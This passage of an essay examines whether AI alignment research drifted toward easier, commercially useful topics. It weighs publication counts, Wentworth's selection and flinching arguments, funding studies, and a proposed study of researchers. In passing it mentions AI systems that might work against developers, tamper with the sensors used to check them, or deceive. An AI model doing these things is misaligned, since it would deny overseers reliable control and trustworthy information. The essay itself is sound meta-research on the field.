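Publication records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk. Delaney and colleagues took their 80 company papers from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, which they searched for safety-related titles with a first author at one of the companies. Besides the many papers on human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, they found 10 on robustness to unusual inputs, 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities and 11 in five smaller categories. They found none on controlling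 AI systems that might work against their developers.

The count covers only one period. It also leaves out unpublished work, which Delaney and colleagues consider a potentially significant limitation because companies may not publish a result if it would help competitors or if nobody wants to write the paper.

The categories are also too broad to show drift within them. The human feedback category covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which already makes chatbots less likely to embarrass the companies that sell them. It also covers debate between AI systems, which was too undeveloped to help any product. A company could move every researcher from debate to RLHF without changing the count. In *What just happened?*, Ngo alleges something close to this. He recalls that leading researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, and writes that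 "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

The count covers an earlier period. Ngo writes that Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, and the older study has no separate category for that topic. Anyone repeating the count would have to apply the same rules to both periods and decide whether papers on automating alignment research are safety research. If the meaning of "alignment research" has broadened, as Ngo claims, a count that uses each period's own labels could show a shift in topics even if nobody's work had changed.

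Repeating the study would also test a prediction. Delaney and colleagues identified three areas where they found few or no papers and didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to work: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour. If companies published many more papers in those areas anyway, the incentives Delaney and colleagues considered would look less important.

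### Selection and flinching

John Wentworth offers two explanations for the field's choice of problems in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined newcomers, one who gives up on a hard problem and one who keeps going with small results. Funders can easily measure whether someone is producing results, but not whether those results make human extinction less likely.

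Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones. Selection can therefore explain why a field's mix of research changes without showing that the change did harm.

Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to human-level AI but needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers. One believes racing is incompatible with safety, while the other holds a view that could just about be stretched to permit racing. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than the original. The second thinker may never have changed a belief to please anyone. He could honestly explain why he held the view, but his account would not show why the company chose it.

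The other explanation is flinching, which happens inside one person's head. Wentworth describes a newcomer studying how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to begin, and she goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the simpler version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Most often, in Wentworth's view, she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful and that is encouragement enough.

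Flinching is a response to discomfort, not to career pressure, although the friends' approval comes close to career pressure. Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment. He says most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruists, which attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks the hardest problems need roughly the skill of a physicist with a PhD. If he is right, the field could have drifted because of whom it recruited, even if every topic had offered equal pay and prestige.

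### Objections to Wentworth

Wentworth writes that if you argue a flincher out of one rationalisation, she will promptly find another. A researcher therefore cannot refute the charge of flinching by argument, because any defence of her work, good or bad, fits the theory. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* called this kind of writing "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' supposed mental failings.

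A commenter doubted that flinching happens much, since people who point out a new difficulty tend to win respect for it. The commenter could accept that it's hard to persuade people that their own work is useless, but was surprised that they would also reject sound arguments about every other kind of useless work. Someone else replied that the distortion spreads, because a person attached to one safety plan may come to believe that AI will never be very capable in some respect, and then be unable to see the flaws in other plans that depend on the same belief.

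Another participant had often told researchers that their approach could not solve the main problem. The researchers seldom denied the difficulty, but usually said the work was still valuable as part of a larger solution or as a step towards something better. This could be a rationalisation, but people doing useful work on part of a large problem would say the same.

Behaviour over several years would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Suppose a researcher says she will spend two years on an easy version of a problem to learn how to attack the hard one. If she moves to the hard version afterwards, her reason was probably real. If she keeps finding new reasons to stay, it becomes more plausible that she is flinching from the hard version, although she might also have learned something that made it look less promising.

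One commenter in the discussion claimed that people in the field had been more open five years earlier. According to this reply, they had more or less said aloud that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related. If that is accurate, people once knew and admitted the kind of motive that the flinching model treats as hidden. But the account is second-hand, and the commenter named no one and gave no examples.

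Other readers objected to Wentworth's low opinion of current research. He assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, says he is not trying to persuade people of this, and links to other essays for the argument. A reader who rejects this premise can accept everything he says about selection and still see no loss of value. One reviewer also said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in the MATS training programme.

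Wentworth praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people were making progress on the hard problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, was flattered but thought blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly. He defended research on interpretability and debate, and argued that frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influence policy far more than a long theoretical essay. He also believes mathematical work is neglected. A reader who agreed with him about the value of mainstream research replied that one more researcher would still do more good in theory, where fewer people work.

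Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. A field that has always been like this has not drifted, however bad its incentives are. To show drift, Wentworth would need evidence that a larger share of researchers once worked on the hard problems, or that those who did worked on them better.

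### Mistakes without career pressure

Wei Dai, a longtime critic of alignment groups' strategies, doubts that outside pressure explains the field's errors. An earlier essay in Ngo's series discussed the pursuit of power and conformity to mainstream machine learning, and Dai replied that it gave too little weight to how bad people in general are at strategy and philosophy. His main example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups. According to Dai, MIRI planned for years to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher.

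Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand the theory of intelligent agents, whereas the companies spent money and computing power on systems they didn't understand. He also asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. Dai traced the plan to about 2013, said he could find no clear retraction until much later, and cited what a former MIRI researcher had told him.

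If Dai is right, a group with much less money and prestige than the AI companies still made a serious strategic error. A bad choice of priorities would then be weak evidence of career pressure, because people also make bad choices without it. His example doesn't show that career pressure had no effect, since a field can suffer from poor judgement and bad incentives at once. To judge its effect, we would need to know whether people under stronger pressure made worse choices than those under weaker pressure, and we can't learn that from a single organisation.

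Ngo blamed irrationality as well as outside pressure. The LessWrong post *did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of the community's mistakes, which includes trusting Anthropic too much and giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform. He traced these mistakes to "deeper irrationalities", one of which was treating an outcome as so inevitable that it hardly matters if you help to bring it about.

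Another participant in that discussion proposed an even simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment. If so, a community that tried equally hard at both would have advanced capabilities more, and its record would look like drift even if everyone had reasoned well.

### Money and research direction in other sciences

Economists have studied how funding affects scientists' choices without asking the scientists about their motives. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes sets money aside for particular topics. He estimated how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction, based on how scientists responded to these offers and how far the topics were from their previous work. He found that even a small change took a substantial amount of funding.

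This result counts against the idea that established researchers readily change topics for funding. It fits better with the example of the 100 newcomers, since a funder may find it cheaper to attract people who haven't yet chosen a specialty than to convert people who have. But Myers studied biomedical scientists, who may have laboratories and trained staff devoted to one line of work. An alignment theorist with a laptop could probably switch for much less money. Changing topics can also make someone's work more or less valuable, and we can't tell which from the cost of the move.

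The conditions of funding can matter as well as the topic. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives selected biomedical researchers long-term support, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Standard NIH grants are for defined projects and have shorter review cycles. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 researchers whom the institute had appointed with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes but did not have its support.

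They estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The institute's researchers also explored more novel topics and published more papers that attracted little notice, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

However, the institute chooses people it expects to do exceptional work. The economists could adjust only for differences in their data, and the institute may have noticed promise that didn't show in a publication record. Its researchers also had more generous support, so the freedom to fail may not account for the whole effect. Citations are an even weaker measure in alignment research than in biology, because a popular paper on a tractable problem may be the kind of success that worries Wentworth.

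Both studies support the claim that funders can influence what scientists do, but neither measures the size of that effect in AI safety or shows whether safety funders have pushed people towards better or worse topics.

### Whether theories of impact hide drift or expose it

Ngo thinks the field made rationalisation easier when it began to judge research by its marginal impact, meaning the difference one more piece of work would make. In *What just happened?* he contrasts this with MIRI's approach in 2015, when its director Nate Soares said the group asked what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Estimating marginal impact, unlike answering MIRI's question, requires predicting how companies and governments will behave, which leaves researchers room to pick convenient scenarios.

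Ngo describes how this can go wrong across a whole community. One person justifies speeding up one contribution to AI progress by assuming that a second will hold progress back, and someone else justifies speeding up the second by pointing to a third. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever safety advocates haven't yet decided to work on. He mentions advocates who have worked to get US visas for AI researchers, and others who are considering a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. Each argument might sound reasonable on its own, but together they would leave almost nothing to slow AI down.

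Ngo compares people who reason this way to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan depends on what everyone else does, and many of them have the same plan. A commenter complained about a related trick, in which people credit their own choices for the good effects of their work but assume the bad effects would have happened anyway.

There is also a good case for researchers stating how they expect their work to improve safety, because others can then check their reasoning and results. Some of the evidence comes from Ngo's own history. Colleagues could object to WebGPT's safety case because someone had stated it. Researchers had said that RLHF would lead to a next step, so Ngo can complain that it never did. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervising advanced AI, and says that neither got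 very far. If the researchers had said only that they found human feedback interesting, nobody could now compare the outcome with the plan.

Avoiding predictions about impact doesn't prevent rationalisation either. In the discussion of Ngo's earlier essay, one participant pointed out that people can also choose moral rules that suit them, or interpret a rule conveniently. For example, people disagree about whether integrity requires only not lying or also volunteering every important fact. Another participant replied that once a community adopts a rule, its members find it harder to abandon unnoticed. Estimates of consequences change whenever the evidence does, so a self-serving change of mind can easily look honest.

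Ngo asks researchers to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove those beliefs or they change their minds. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them.

The two sides largely agree on this point. A theory of impact can expose drift if a researcher writes it down before starting, with a date and a result that would make her stop. One that she writes afterwards, in reply to critics, is much less useful because she can fit it to whatever happened. Even a theory written beforehand can fail to expose drift if she sets herself an easy target.

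### Whether the abandoned work was better

A researcher who says the topic she dropped mattered more is comparing finished projects with ones that have had no chance to fail. Her judgement is still some evidence if she knows both topics well.

Sam Marks of Anthropic asked Ngo for a fuller comparison. Marks agreed that much alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up investment. But he thought almost any progress on alignment would do this, because many of the visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. To illustrate the possible benefits, he described how systems as capable as today's could be worse. They could be more inclined to cause havoc, fail to produce readable text that roughly follows their reasoning, or be useless for any task without a checkable answer, including much of the work of investigating AI behaviour.

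Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than people expected, but attributed most of this to luck. He declined to attempt the full comparison, so the loss of value remains unproven. If the comparison is as hard as Ngo believes, Marks can't establish a gain either.

Another commenter on *What just happened?* tried to avoid the problem by asking who else would have done the work. The commenter argued that companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers and executives can see. Safety researchers who fix those faults early may mostly help companies move faster, and the field loses years it could have spent on problems that are harder to explain. Someone replied that early work may still improve safety, because a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough for governments to halt development. The same person accepted a weaker claim, that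 work on obvious problems makes less difference than people expect.

If even the weaker version is right, the loss from a change of topic can depend on where the researcher works. Delaney and colleagues similarly warn funders that they may waste money on research that companies will do anyway. An independent researcher who leaves a neglected topic to work on human feedback would then be a greater loss than a company researcher who does the same, unless someone else takes up the neglected topic.

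When one researcher drops a topic and another continues with it, comparing their later results offers a rare chance to check the first researcher's regret. The second may be more talented or luckier, and the results may take decades to matter, but the comparison is better evidence than the first researcher's guess about what would have happened if they had continued.

### A study that could separate the explanations

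A study could follow newcomers from the time they enter a training programme, a doctorate or a first job. At the start and every six months afterwards, participants would rank a fixed list of research topics by their value for safety. They would also say what they would work on if every topic offered the same pay, publication prospects and standing, and what evidence would change their minds. The investigators would lock these answers against later revision and keep them from employers and funders.

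The investigators would separately record every change of job, adviser and grant. Assessors who had not seen the rankings would sort each participant's work by topic, including unpublished projects where employers allowed it. The study would keep following people who left the field and would include applicants whom programmes and funders had turned down.

The explanations predict different patterns:

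| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Career pressure on choices | Work moves towards a new employer's or funder's topics, but the person's ranking stays the same |
| Incentives that change beliefs | The ranking moves towards those topics after the job or grant arrives |
| An honest change of view | The ranking changes after new evidence, including among people whose jobs and funding stayed the same |
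| Selection | Few people change their rankings or their work, but those with unpopular topics leave or never get in |
| Flinching | People leave hard topics soon after starting them, with no change in job, funding or ranking |

Some cases would remain ambiguous. A researcher might talk herself into liking a company's topics before she applies there, which would make her change of view look honest. Comparing applicants who narrowly win a grant with those who narrowly miss it could help. The two groups are probably much alike, so a later difference in their rankings or work is likely to come from the grant.

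The field is small, which would limit what this comparison could find. With 30 applicants who narrowly won a grant and 30 who narrowly missed one, and about half of them changing topic, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The study could detect an effect if the grant led a quarter or more of its recipients to change topic, but would probably miss it if the grant led only a tenth to do so. Several funders would have to pool several years of records to supply enough cases.

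Taking part could also change how people behave. A researcher who has written that theory matters most may feel obliged to stay with it, or may notice a conflict she would otherwise have ignored. The investigators could ask a randomly chosen group for their rankings only at the start and end, then check whether that group changed topics more often than the rest.

The investigators would need judgements from outside the group to learn anything about the loss of value. They could ask researchers with opposing views, including some who share Wentworth's outlook and some who share Marks's, to rate anonymous descriptions of the projects people dropped and the ones they took up instead. If both camps usually preferred the dropped projects, that would be fairly strong evidence of a loss. If each camp preferred its own kind of work, the records could still show that career incentives had changed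 what people worked on, but not whether the change had hurt safety.
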